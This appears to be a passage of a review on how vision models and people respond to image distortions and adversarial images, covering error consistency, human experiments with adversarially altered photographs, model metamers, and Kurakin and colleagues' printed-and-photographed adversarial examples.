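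The models' large advantage on stickers and shapes probably has little to do with recognising objects. These distortions covered more than 60% of the object at the weakest level and more than 90% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used what remained of the background. That strategy works on this test because the photographs come from ImageNet, and most of the models had trained on other ImageNet photographs. The scores therefore do not show that a model would recognise a mostly hidden fish in an unusual place.

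Another possible reason is that some models had been trained on images with missing parts. EVA-G learned partly by filling in those parts, so covered objects were more familiar to it than assumed in the design of the test. BEiT v2 also learned this way, but it scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so such training does not help with every kind of covering.

Li and colleagues give two more reasons to think their distortions are less familiar to the models than those in ImageNet-C. Models are less accurate on them, and the distorted images are further from LAION's web images on a standard statistic for comparing image collections, at about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Neither result fully distinguishes unfamiliar distortions from strong ones. The researchers had adjusted the strongest level until either people or a typical transformer fell to chance, which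 would make the test hard even if the distortions were familiar.

The argument about web data is still plausible, so part of the progress up to 2021 may have come from training on images with noise and blur. This is unlikely to explain all of the progress, because the best models also handled distortions that were probably absent from their training data.

The researchers also trained one transformer on about 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. As in 2018, a network trained on the exact distortion was far more accurate than people. The distorted images evidently contain much more information about the right answer than people managed to use, at least without practice.

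### Errors on the new distortions

Error consistency (κ) between the models and people on LAION-C was at most about 0.45, roughly the same range as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Their data only partly support this, because a single person saw each distorted image, and how well people agree with one another on these images is therefore unknown. On the cue-conflict images of 2020, κ between two people was only 0.331, so 0.4 is not obviously low.

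Mixing easy and hard images can also raise κ considerably. Suppose two observers are each 95% accurate on mildly distorted images and 10% accurate on severely distorted ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. They agree on 90.5% of the mild images and 82% of the severe ones, and κ is 0 for each group analysed separately. If the groups are combined in equal numbers, the observers are 52.5% accurate, chance agreement is about 50%, observed agreement is about 86%, and κ is 0.72, only because both observers find severe distortions harder. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating κ separately for each distortion and strength. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a list of all the human answers, and if that list mixed the five strengths, their κ values are too high.

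They also tested two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the images. Overall, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person, but both scored below the average person on mosaics and glitched images.

In examples the researchers collected, some of the models' explanations for their answers described things that were not in the picture. Gemini labelled a fish in a mosaic as a dog and mentioned its head and front legs. GPT-4o labelled a fruit as a butterfly because many of the mosaic's small pictures seemed to show butterflies. When GPT-4o was wrong about an image with stickers, it had typically based its answer on the stickers and missed the picture underneath.

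These examples were selected, so they do not show how often such errors occur, and a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. Still, one would also expect small pieces to override the whole picture in a classifier that depends on local shape. Both models date from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Comparing errors at equal difficulty

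Errors are hard to compare across distortions because a blur setting of 5 and a contrast of 5% have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used human accuracy as the common scale in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. They took people's answers on 14 of the 17 sets from 2021, with four people for each distortion at each strength. They converted each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, then calculated how far the average for each condition fell below the average for undistorted images, in standard deviations of the undistorted scores.

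On undistorted images, the converted scores had a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get half of the images right under some distortion, the converted score is 0, which puts that distortion at (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6, on the scale. Two distortions that look nothing alike can therefore have the same value if people are equally accurate on both.

A statistical grouping method divided the conditions into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as on undistorted images. In the next two, which can be called mild and strong distortion, they did worse but still recognised many objects. In the last, they were guessing. Xu and colleagues left that group out of their comparison with models because agreement with guesses means little.

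The researchers tested 31 models: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and versions of CLIP and BLIP, which learn from images paired with text. The researchers call the CLIP and BLIP models vision-language models but used them here as classifiers, and they are quite different from chat systems such as GPT-4o. Besides error consistency, the researchers measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category, again corrected for chance. They averaged the two measures and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, so a ratio of 1 would mean the two levels of agreement were equal.

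CLIP and BLIP made the most consistently human-like errors. Under mild distortion, they and the convolutional networks agreed with people more than the transformers did. Under strong distortion, the transformers agreed with people about as much as CLIP and BLIP did, and the convolutional networks agreed less, with a κ close to zero on heavily blurred or noisy images. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but its statistical comparisons support the order given here.

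No model came near the human level overall. Models came closest under mild distortion, where several chose the same wrong categories as people almost as often as other people did.

It is less clear why CLIP and BLIP are more human-like. Learning from text may help, since words group objects the way people do. But CLIP was also trained on hundreds of millions of images, while most of the other models were trained only on ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from the effect of more images. Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the difference between families comes from design and how much from training. They also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers, though one model out of nine is unlikely to have changed the order.

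People's pattern of errors depended more on how hard a condition was than on the type of distortion. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that something in the image itself was misleading. As the distortion increased, their errors varied more from person to person. A model can therefore agree with people about equally well in two conditions but come much closer to the level of agreement between people in the harder one, because people agree less with one another there.

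### How equal accuracy can hide different errors

Xu and colleagues found that transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted or lightly distorted images, but made the least human-like errors under mild distortion. In 2021, Noisy Student combined very high accuracy with low error consistency. Both results are easy to explain if observers rely on different cues, because they would then tend to make errors on different images.

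Suppose a distortion spoils the outline of the object in 20 out of 100 images and the texture in another 20, with 4 images in both groups. A person who relies on outlines and a network that relies on texture will each get 80 right. Both will be wrong on 4 images, the number expected by chance, so κ is 0. If more training then halves the network's errors, from 20 to 10 overall and from 4 to 2 on the images the person also gets wrong, its accuracy rises to 90% but κ stays at 0. Similarly, in the twelve sets of 2021, more robust models were no closer to people in their errors.

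Before that extra training, the person gets 16 of the network's 20 errors right. Such errors baffle people, and comparing accuracy does not reveal them. They are also the easiest to catch, since a person who classified the same 100 images independently would disagree with the network on all 16. If the person and the network had made the same 20 errors, comparing their answers would have revealed only those where they chose different wrong categories.

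## Adversarial images shown to people

Adversarial changes, unlike noise and blur, are aimed at a network, and early researchers judged their effect on people mostly by looking at the pictures. Controlled experiments since 2018 have found that people's answers shift towards the category the attacker chose. People may share the networks' weakness in a milder form, or they may be responding to visible traces of the target category in the altered images, such as a hint of fur or an ear. The form of the question matters a great deal, because someone who has to choose between "cat" and "dog" may pick "dog" slightly more often than chance without seeing a dog in the image.

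### Photographs shown for a sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on transfer because they could not compute the gradient of a person's answer. They attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. They also added a layer that blurs the image towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not depend on detail people cannot see. They set ε to 32, which allows changes large enough to notice on a screen, and kept only the photographs that fooled all ten networks.

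Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of flickering high-contrast noise. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. For comparison, the researchers also added each adversarial change to the photograph upside down. This keeps the amount and kind of added noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture.

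Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations, higher on the adversarial photographs than on these controls. In the cat and dog test, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial photographs. Accuracy fell much further for two networks that had not been used to make the images. They scored 85% to 95% on the controls and 6% to 17% on the adversarial photographs.

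People might still have made the extra errors only because the change spoiled the picture, since a change aligned with an animal may hide more of it than the same change upside down. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might show an aeroplane, altered so that networks classified it as a dog, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Each answer was the target of half of the changes, so if the changes only made the pictures harder to see, people would choose the targeted answer half of the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups.

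This is good evidence that the changes carried information about their targets and that people used it. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. However, participants had to press one of two buttons for a picture that showed neither animal, so we can infer which answer they favoured but little about whether anyone mistook an aeroplane for a dog.

Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time are not fooled, based on inspecting the images and on an email survey of 13 people about one picture of a spider. They suggested that feedback connections in the brain might protect people. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial photographs and 8.9% on the controls. They concluded that part of the original effect might come from the change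 obscuring the animal. The 4.6-point gap is within the range found with the brief display, so the short glimpse may matter less than the original experiment suggested. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different participants and settings.

### Much smaller changes and no time limit

Most attacks on networks use changes smaller than ε = 32, so Veerabadran and colleagues tested values of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They also designed a task in which the picture's main content could not determine the answer. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

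In one experiment, the photograph showed a cat, and the attack had raised the networks' cat score for one copy and lowered it for the other. People chose the higher-scoring copy 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. The attack may have caused this just by sharpening one copy and blurring the other. In the next experiment, the photograph showed something other than a cat, and the control copy contained a mirror image of the same adversarial change. The bias toward the adversarial copy was 5 to 7 points.

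The third experiment gives the clearest evidence. One copy of a photograph, such as a picture of an omelette, was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials participants were asked to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices changed with the question in the direction that the networks predicted. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy would not produce this change, because it would favour the same copy under both questions. The bias was again 5 to 7 points, averaged over the four sizes of change.

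The effect was detectable even with ε at 2, where people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Suppose an observer follows the adversarial change on some trials and guesses on the rest. A score of 52% then means following the change on 4% of trials and guessing the predicted copy on half of the other 96%. Under this simple model, the network followed the change on about 71% of trials, nearly eighteen times as often as people did.

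When people classified adversarial images one at a time, they made few errors, even with ε at 16. A person can therefore be biased towards "cat" when comparing two pictures of omelettes and still be sure that both show omelettes. People's bias on individual images also correlated only weakly with the network's, at between 0.13 and 0.29 in the three experiments.

These images may have influenced people more than a standard attack, fitted to one network at one viewing angle, would have. To allow for different screens and viewing angles, the researchers made changes that still worked after the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted. Elsayed and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial examples made to survive such transformations, or to fool many networks, sometimes look to people more like the target class.

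A further experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues supports the idea that people were responding to structure in the changes. They showed people two altered copies of a photograph, one made using convolutional networks and the other using vision transformers, both changed towards the same category. People judged the transformer copy closer to the target category about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer changes followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges.

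### Guessing what the machine saw

In an altered photograph, the changes compete with the original object. The meaningless patterns of Nguyen and colleagues contain no such object, so they allow a more direct test of whether people can find what the network found. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight online experiments, most with about 200 people. Besides the meaningless patterns, they used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

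In the first experiment, people saw a pattern with the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. A random alternative is easy to rule out, because an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel even to someone who sees no bagel in it. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel", 91% of people still did better than chance.

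In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often they agree with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, a person guessing at random matches the network on one of 48 images on average. The original scoring counted anyone who matched it on two images as agreeing, along with half of those who matched it on one, so about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The table compares the two measures across the experiments.

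| Images and task | Number of choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns resembling static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
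| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Nearly everyone could get some information from the patterns, but with 48 labels to choose from, people disagreed with the network on about nine images in ten. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with it on even half of the images. Agreement was also concentrated in a few patterns. The one the network labeled "chain-link fence" looked like a chain-link fence, but agreement on 21 of the 48 patterns was at or below chance.

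Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random wrong answers for ten of the patterns with labels that shared an obvious visual feature with the image. One pattern, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a glowing orange curve, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. Agreement with the network on these ten images fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, including these alternatives.

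This experiment shows that people often used a colour or curve to narrow down the options. The researchers chose alternatives that would attract people, so the 28.5% is not a neutral estimate of human agreement. Neither percentage measures how much people and networks have in common in general, because random alternatives make the task too easy and hand-picked ones make it unusually hard.

People's agreement with the network depended just as much on the choice of image. The same evolutionary method had produced several patterns for each category, and the network assigned them all to that category with equal confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which pattern looked most and least like its category, then tested other groups on the two sets. Agreement was well above chance for the best patterns and significantly below chance for the worst. If people and the network had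 been using the same features, changing the pattern should have affected agreement less.

They made their own static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people which of three matched a given category. Overall, people agreed with the networks at chance level, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single image. For patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement was above chance when the alternatives were random but below chance when they were hand-picked.

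Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggested that the eye may be unable to resolve such changes, in which case missing them would not be evidence about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object changes colour or pose, changes that people see clearly and disregard. This objection is fair for those failures, but a change of one or two steps per pixel may still be too faint for the eye to detect.

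Zhou and Firestone distinguish between what something looks like and what people think it is, and this distinction holds despite the criticism of their numbers. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. The classifiers in these experiments could not express that difference. The participants also had to pick a label, so their answers cannot show that they recognised anything.

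### Changes chosen by a robust network

The shifts described so far came from attacks on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to choose the image changes, and the effect on people was much larger.

Their main limit on the total change was 30. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed 0.5 on the same scale, for much smaller images. A change of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image shifts each number by about 20 steps out of 255. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects people's ability to recognise objects.

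The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When changes generated with a robust network were designed to disrupt the original category, about 90% of answers no longer named it. When they were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size generated with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, did not work either.

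The results probably differ from those of Elsayed and colleagues mainly because a different network was used to set the direction of the change. The size of the change cannot explain the difference, since Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 steps per pixel and raised errors by only a few points. Bartoldson and colleagues had earlier found, consistent with this explanation, that some altered images misled their robust network and most of their raters in the same way.

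The brief display probably doesn't explain the effect either, because Gaziv and colleagues found much the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. People were still somewhat less sensitive than machines. The change generally had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as those of a second robust network.

One objection is that these are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense. If a small alteration makes a dog look like a bird to most people, the correct label has arguably changed, and a network that answers "bird" has made no mistake. The alteration needed is still surprisingly small. A typical change of 20 steps is visible, so the experiment does not show that the geometric theorems apply to people, but people's categories are clearly less stable than tests with random noise had suggested.

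The forced choice again makes recognition look better than it was. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target category 70% of the time, more often than for any other kind of starting image. Yet the researchers note that for some categories the method often failed to produce convincing images from noise. With nothing else in the picture, a weak resemblance to the target category is enough for people to pick it from the nine options.

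### Images that only the network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite of an adversarial example, a completely different picture that leaves the network's response almost the same. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of the network as a natural photograph did. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the pairs of physically different lights that people see as the same colour.

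If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. Groups of about twenty people classified metamers from ten networks into 16 categories. People were less accurate on metamers matched at later stages of the networks and close to chance on those matched at the last stages, although the networks still recognised them as well as the original photographs. Many looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to these showed no reliable pattern.

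Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, so a preference for texture does not explain the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, but those from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural photographs. Robustness itself does not seem to explain the improvement, since greater robustness was not significantly associated with more recognisable metamers across 25 adversarially trained networks.

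Other networks often failed on the same metamers as people. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that affect people and other networks, including networks trained for the same task. Part of the apparent gap between people and machines is therefore specific to individual networks, as are the faults that some adversarial examples exploit.

Starting the search from noise probably makes the result look worse. There may be many recognisable images that a network treats as equal to a photograph, but the search will tend to find noisy ones. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth images, people recognised an ordinary network's metamers more often, though still less often than those of an adversarially trained network. *MAME* uses feedback from human perception to explore metamers.

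Metamers are evidence against a simple version of the view that people and networks share the same weaknesses. A network can respond to one of these images just as it does to a photograph of a dog, while people see no dog in it and their answers don't show even a weaker form of the network's response.

### Measurements from brains

Brain measurements could in principle detect a response too weak to affect anyone's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Han and colleagues that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, and found that the early visual cortex represents adversarial changes differently from random noise. This difference is necessary for the behavioural effects, because people could not be influenced by the specific pattern of a change if their brains treated it exactly like noise. But the condition is easily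 met, since the two kinds of change look different and the early visual cortex responds to many differences unrelated to recognising objects.

Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence. In a 2020 study also described by Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images towards a target category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, but the alterations were not subtle. Gaziv and colleagues cite other work in which adversarially trained networks predicted very small image changes that neurons in the primate visual system were unexpectedly sensitive to. A single neuron's sensitivity does not by itself cause a recognition error, because recognition depends on many neurons together.

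### A shared weakness or a visible trace

The two readings are closer than they seem. If people are slightly sensitive to some of the non-robust features that networks use, then the altered image contains a trace of its target that both people and networks respond to. For an ordinary network, that trace can override everything else in the photograph, whereas people mostly follow it when nothing else can guide their choice.

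Someone who must say which of two nearly identical pictures of omelettes looks more like a cat can only use whatever small difference there is, and a perfect observer would do the same. Relying on that difference is hardly a weakness, so the 52% in the experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues is evidence of sensitivity. A shared weakness would mean that people misread a photograph whose correct category they could still identify on careful inspection.

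Adversarial changes can bias people's judgments even when people can't point to what influenced them. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence that more noticeable changes had a larger effect, and they found a bias at ε = 2, where few people would notice any change. This is the best argument against attributing the whole effect to visible features such as ears and fur. But the bias also grew with ε and was related to edges in the changes, as one would expect if people were picking up faint structure.

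The extra errors that Elsayed and colleagues found come closest to showing a weakness that people share with vision models, because the right answer was available and people chose the wrong one. It is unclear how many of those errors occurred because parts of the animal were obscured. Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects, but it is less clear that these were errors. Asking people to describe the images in their own words, with unlimited time, would help show whether they had briefly misread a picture of a dog or the picture had come to look like a bird.

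People may also resist ordinary attacks partly because researchers can't search for images that fool a person as effectively as they can for images that fool a computer vision model. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds, since researchers with a more accurate model of human vision might find smaller changes that work just as well.

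## Printed and photographed images: the experiment of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio

In the experiments on classifiers so far, the attacker altered an image file and gave it directly to the model. Someone who wants to fool a camera controls only the scene in front of it. Printers reproduce colours inexactly, indoor light varies and lenses blur fine detail, which together can change a pixel value by more than the attack did. In 2016 it was therefore reasonable to expect a camera to erase adversarial changes.

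Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered photographs, photographing the printouts with a phone and classifying the results. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* came out as a preprint in July 2016 and appeared in the workshop track of ICLR 2017, a machine-learning conference. It later became a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), edited by Yampolskiy.

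### Attacks that take many small steps

The researchers compared three attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by ε in a single step. The other two take many steps of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale and recompute the gradient after each step.

The *basic iterative method* starts with the original image, X₀ = X, and repeats

X_{N+1} = Clip( X_N + α · sign(∇ₓ J(X_N, y_true)) ),

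where J is the loss, y_true the correct label and α the step size, here 1. Clip trims any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. With ε at 16, the method takes 20 steps. A pixel value of 100 reaches 116 after 16 steps if the gradient always pushes it up, and then stays there. If the gradient keeps changing direction, the value ends up closer to 100. Projected gradient descent, the attack used in adversarial training, is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point.

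Both the fast method and the basic iterative method push the network away from the correct label without choosing a wrong one. ImageNet has so many breeds of dog that the result may only be one sled dog mistaken for another. The *iterative least-likely-class method* aims for a worse mistake. It finds y_LL, the category to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, and lowers the loss for that category:

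X_{N+1} = Clip( X_N − α · sign(∇ₓ J(X_N, y_LL)) ).

For a picture of a dog, the target of the least-likely-class method might be an aeroplane. This is the most damaging of the three methods when the attacker can alter the file directly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested an Inception v3 model on 50,000 images with ε at 16. Its accuracy was 78.3% on unaltered images, 25.9% under the basic iterative method and 0.7% under the least-likely-class method.

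### Sheets of paper and a phone

For the printing experiment, Kurakin and colleagues tested each attack with ε at 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each combination, they altered 102 randomly drawn ImageNet photographs and printed each altered image together with its original on an ordinary office printer. The originals served as a control, since they went through the same printer and camera.

The researchers took the photographs by hand in normal indoor light, with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page. They did not control the angle, distance or lighting precisely, to see whether this variation would destroy changes that depend on exact pixel values. Codes in the corners of each sheet allowed software to straighten the photograph and cut out the individual images. If the software could not find a code, the researchers discarded the whole photograph, and they typically lost 3% to 6% of the images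 this way.

They also ran each test on 102 images preselected because the network classified them correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, with at least 80% confidence in its top answer. The random set estimates how often an attack works on an arbitrary picture, and the preselected set estimates how often it works when the attacker can choose the picture.

### Counting the attacks that a camera undoes

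The researchers defined the *destruction rate* to measure how many attacks fail after printing and photographing. They took the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and calculated the share that the network classified correctly again once the altered images were printed and photographed.

Suppose a network classifies 8 of 10 original images correctly, and an attack fools it on 6 of those 8. After those 6 altered images are printed and photographed, the network classifies 2 of them correctly. The destruction rate is 2/6, or 33%. The calculation excludes the 2 images that the network misclassified from the start and the 2 on which the attack failed.

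The destruction rate can be high even if accuracy stays the same. In the example, the network correctly classifies 2 of the 10 altered images before printing, because the attack failed on them. If it misclassifies both after they are photographed but correctly classifies 2 of the other 8, its accuracy is still 2 out of 10.

### What survived

The table gives the results with ε at 16. Accuracy here means that the network's first answer was correct.

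| Attack and set of images | Altered files | Photographs of altered images | Photographs of originals | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, random | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, random | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class, random | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Fast, preselected | 0% | 5.1% | 81.8% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, preselected | 0% | 60.0% | 93.3% | 60.0% |
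| Least-likely-class, preselected | 0% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the altered images barely weakened the fast method. The network correctly classified 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of their photographs. It correctly classified 79.8% of the photographs of the original images, so the printer and camera cannot account for most of the errors. When the correct label only had to be among the network's five most probable answers, accuracy was 67.7% on photographs of the altered images and 91.9% on photographs of the originals.

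The figures of 36.3% and 36.4% are nearly identical, but some images changed in each direction. A destruction rate of 12.5% means that the network got about 6 of 48 images right again after they were photographed. About as many must have gone from right to wrong.

The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on image files but the least effective on printed images. It reduced the network's accuracy to 1.0% on the altered files, but accuracy was 60.0% on photographs of their printouts. The network correctly classified 71.1% of the photographs of the original images, so the attack lowered accuracy on photographs by about 11 percentage points, compared with 43 for the fast method.

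Smaller changes lost more of their effect when the images were printed and photographed. With ε at 2, the fast method reduced accuracy on photographs from 65.7% to 54.5%. With ε at 4, the least-likely-class method reduced accuracy on the files to 9.8%, but accuracy on the photographs was 75.8%, almost the same as the 76.8% for the originals.

The experiment did not include printed images with random noise of the same size, so it did not show directly whether the direction of the change still mattered on paper. The direction very probably did matter, given how well networks withstand random noise in image files.

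### Why the strongest attack on files did worst on paper

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods make subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. This is partly because the changes are smaller. With ε at 16, the fast method moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16 levels. An iterative attack moves a value that far only if the gradient keeps the same direction. If each of the 20 one-level moves were in a random direction, the typical shift would be √20, or about 4.5 levels. Real gradients are not random, so the true figure is probably higher, but a printing error of a few levels could still cancel much of the change.

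The iterative changes may also depend on details of one particular network. In the companion study, Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial examples that had fooled one Inception v3 network and tested them on another, trained from a different random starting point. With ε at 16, the second network misclassified 56% of the examples made with the fast method, 46% of those made with the basic iterative method and 13% of those made with the least-likely-class method. The methods rank in the same order by how well their examples survive being printed and photographed. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the weights of the network they were made for, but they did not investigate this further. A change that works only for an exact match between image and weights would fail if either were altered, and photographing a print alters the image.

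The researchers found further support in the preselected images. Letting the attacker choose the picture made the fast method more effective, as one would expect, and accuracy on the photographs fell from 36.4% to 5.1%. But it made the least-likely-class method less effective, and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 87.5%. The researchers concluded that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed.

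But the preselection also made the pictures easier. The least-likely-class method fools the network on nearly every file, so requiring the attack to succeed removed few images, and the selection mostly removed pictures the network already found difficult. As a result, the network's accuracy on photographs of the originals was 95.8%, compared with 71.1% in the random set. Relative to the originals, the attack lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on the preselected images and 11 on the random ones, which is hardly a difference with so few images. For the basic iterative method, the drop was larger on the preselected images, at 33 points compared with 24. The preselected sets therefore add little to the case for overfitting, and the transfer results are better evidence.

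### Blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast

Printing and photographing change an image in several ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues used a computer to apply one change at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again with ε at 16. Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect, with destruction rates below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression did more damage, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. None of these changes destroyed every adversarial example, and those made with the fast method again survived best.

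Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value from 100 to 116 and lowers its neighbour from 100 to 84. Brightening the picture by 20 gives 136 and 104, so the difference stays at 32. Reducing the contrast by a fifth shrinks it to about 26. Blurring the two values together returns both to 100, which removes the change. JPEG compression similarly discards fine detail to save space.

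These tests do not show how much each kind of change contributed to the results on paper, because the researchers did not match the strength of the changes to those made by the actual printer and camera. Colour errors can matter too, since a printer does not shift all colours by the same amount. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that, on average, 99.34% of pixels differed between digital and printed versions of adversarial patches. This figure does not measure the size of the differences, because even a pixel that is off by one step counts as different. The printed patches also had less effect on object detectors, whose average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one.

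### A phone app with a different model

In the main experiment, the attacker had the weights of the network that later classified the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that classifies images from a phone's camera. They made the adversarial images with Inception v3, while the app used a different model. In one example, the app recognised a printed picture of a washing machine but misclassified adversarial copies with ε at 4 and 8. The researchers repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event.

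This shows that an adversarial image can still work after it is photographed and given to a different model. The researchers showed the app only several images and gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often this would work. The transfer rates from the companion study suggest that many attempts would fail. Kurakin and colleagues found that only 47% of the fast method's successful images also fooled Inception v4, a later network of the same family, even when the images were not printed or photographed.

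### How far the result extends

With about 100 images per test, chance alone can move a result of 36% by about nine percentage points in either direction. The 43-point gap between altered and original photographs is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. Each test also used its own random set of images, and accuracy on the original files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across these sets, so attacks are best compared by how much each result differs from its own control. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, later took more than 3,000 photographs by hand to test an attack that simulates the printer and camera in advance.

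In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a small scale with newer equipment and got similar results. They used a ResNet-50, a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. The network classified five of six original images correctly, both as files and as photographs. After an iterative attack with ε at 16, it classified none of the files correctly but still classified two of the photographs correctly. After a single-step attack, it classified two images correctly in both forms. Six images are too few to rank the attacks. When the researchers accounted for the printer and camera in computing the change, the network classified no photograph correctly after an iterative attack, even with ε at 4.

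The viewing conditions favoured the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that such printouts seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. The software also straightened each photograph and cropped out the image at its original size, so the altered pixels ended up roughly where the attack had put them. A system that has to find an object in a wider scene would often crop it less precisely and at a different size.

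The main experiment also tested only one network, which had no adversarial training. Its percentages therefore cannot be applied to current classifiers, let alone to vision-language models. The general finding depends less on that network, since adversarial images seen through a camera also fooled the app and the ResNet-50.

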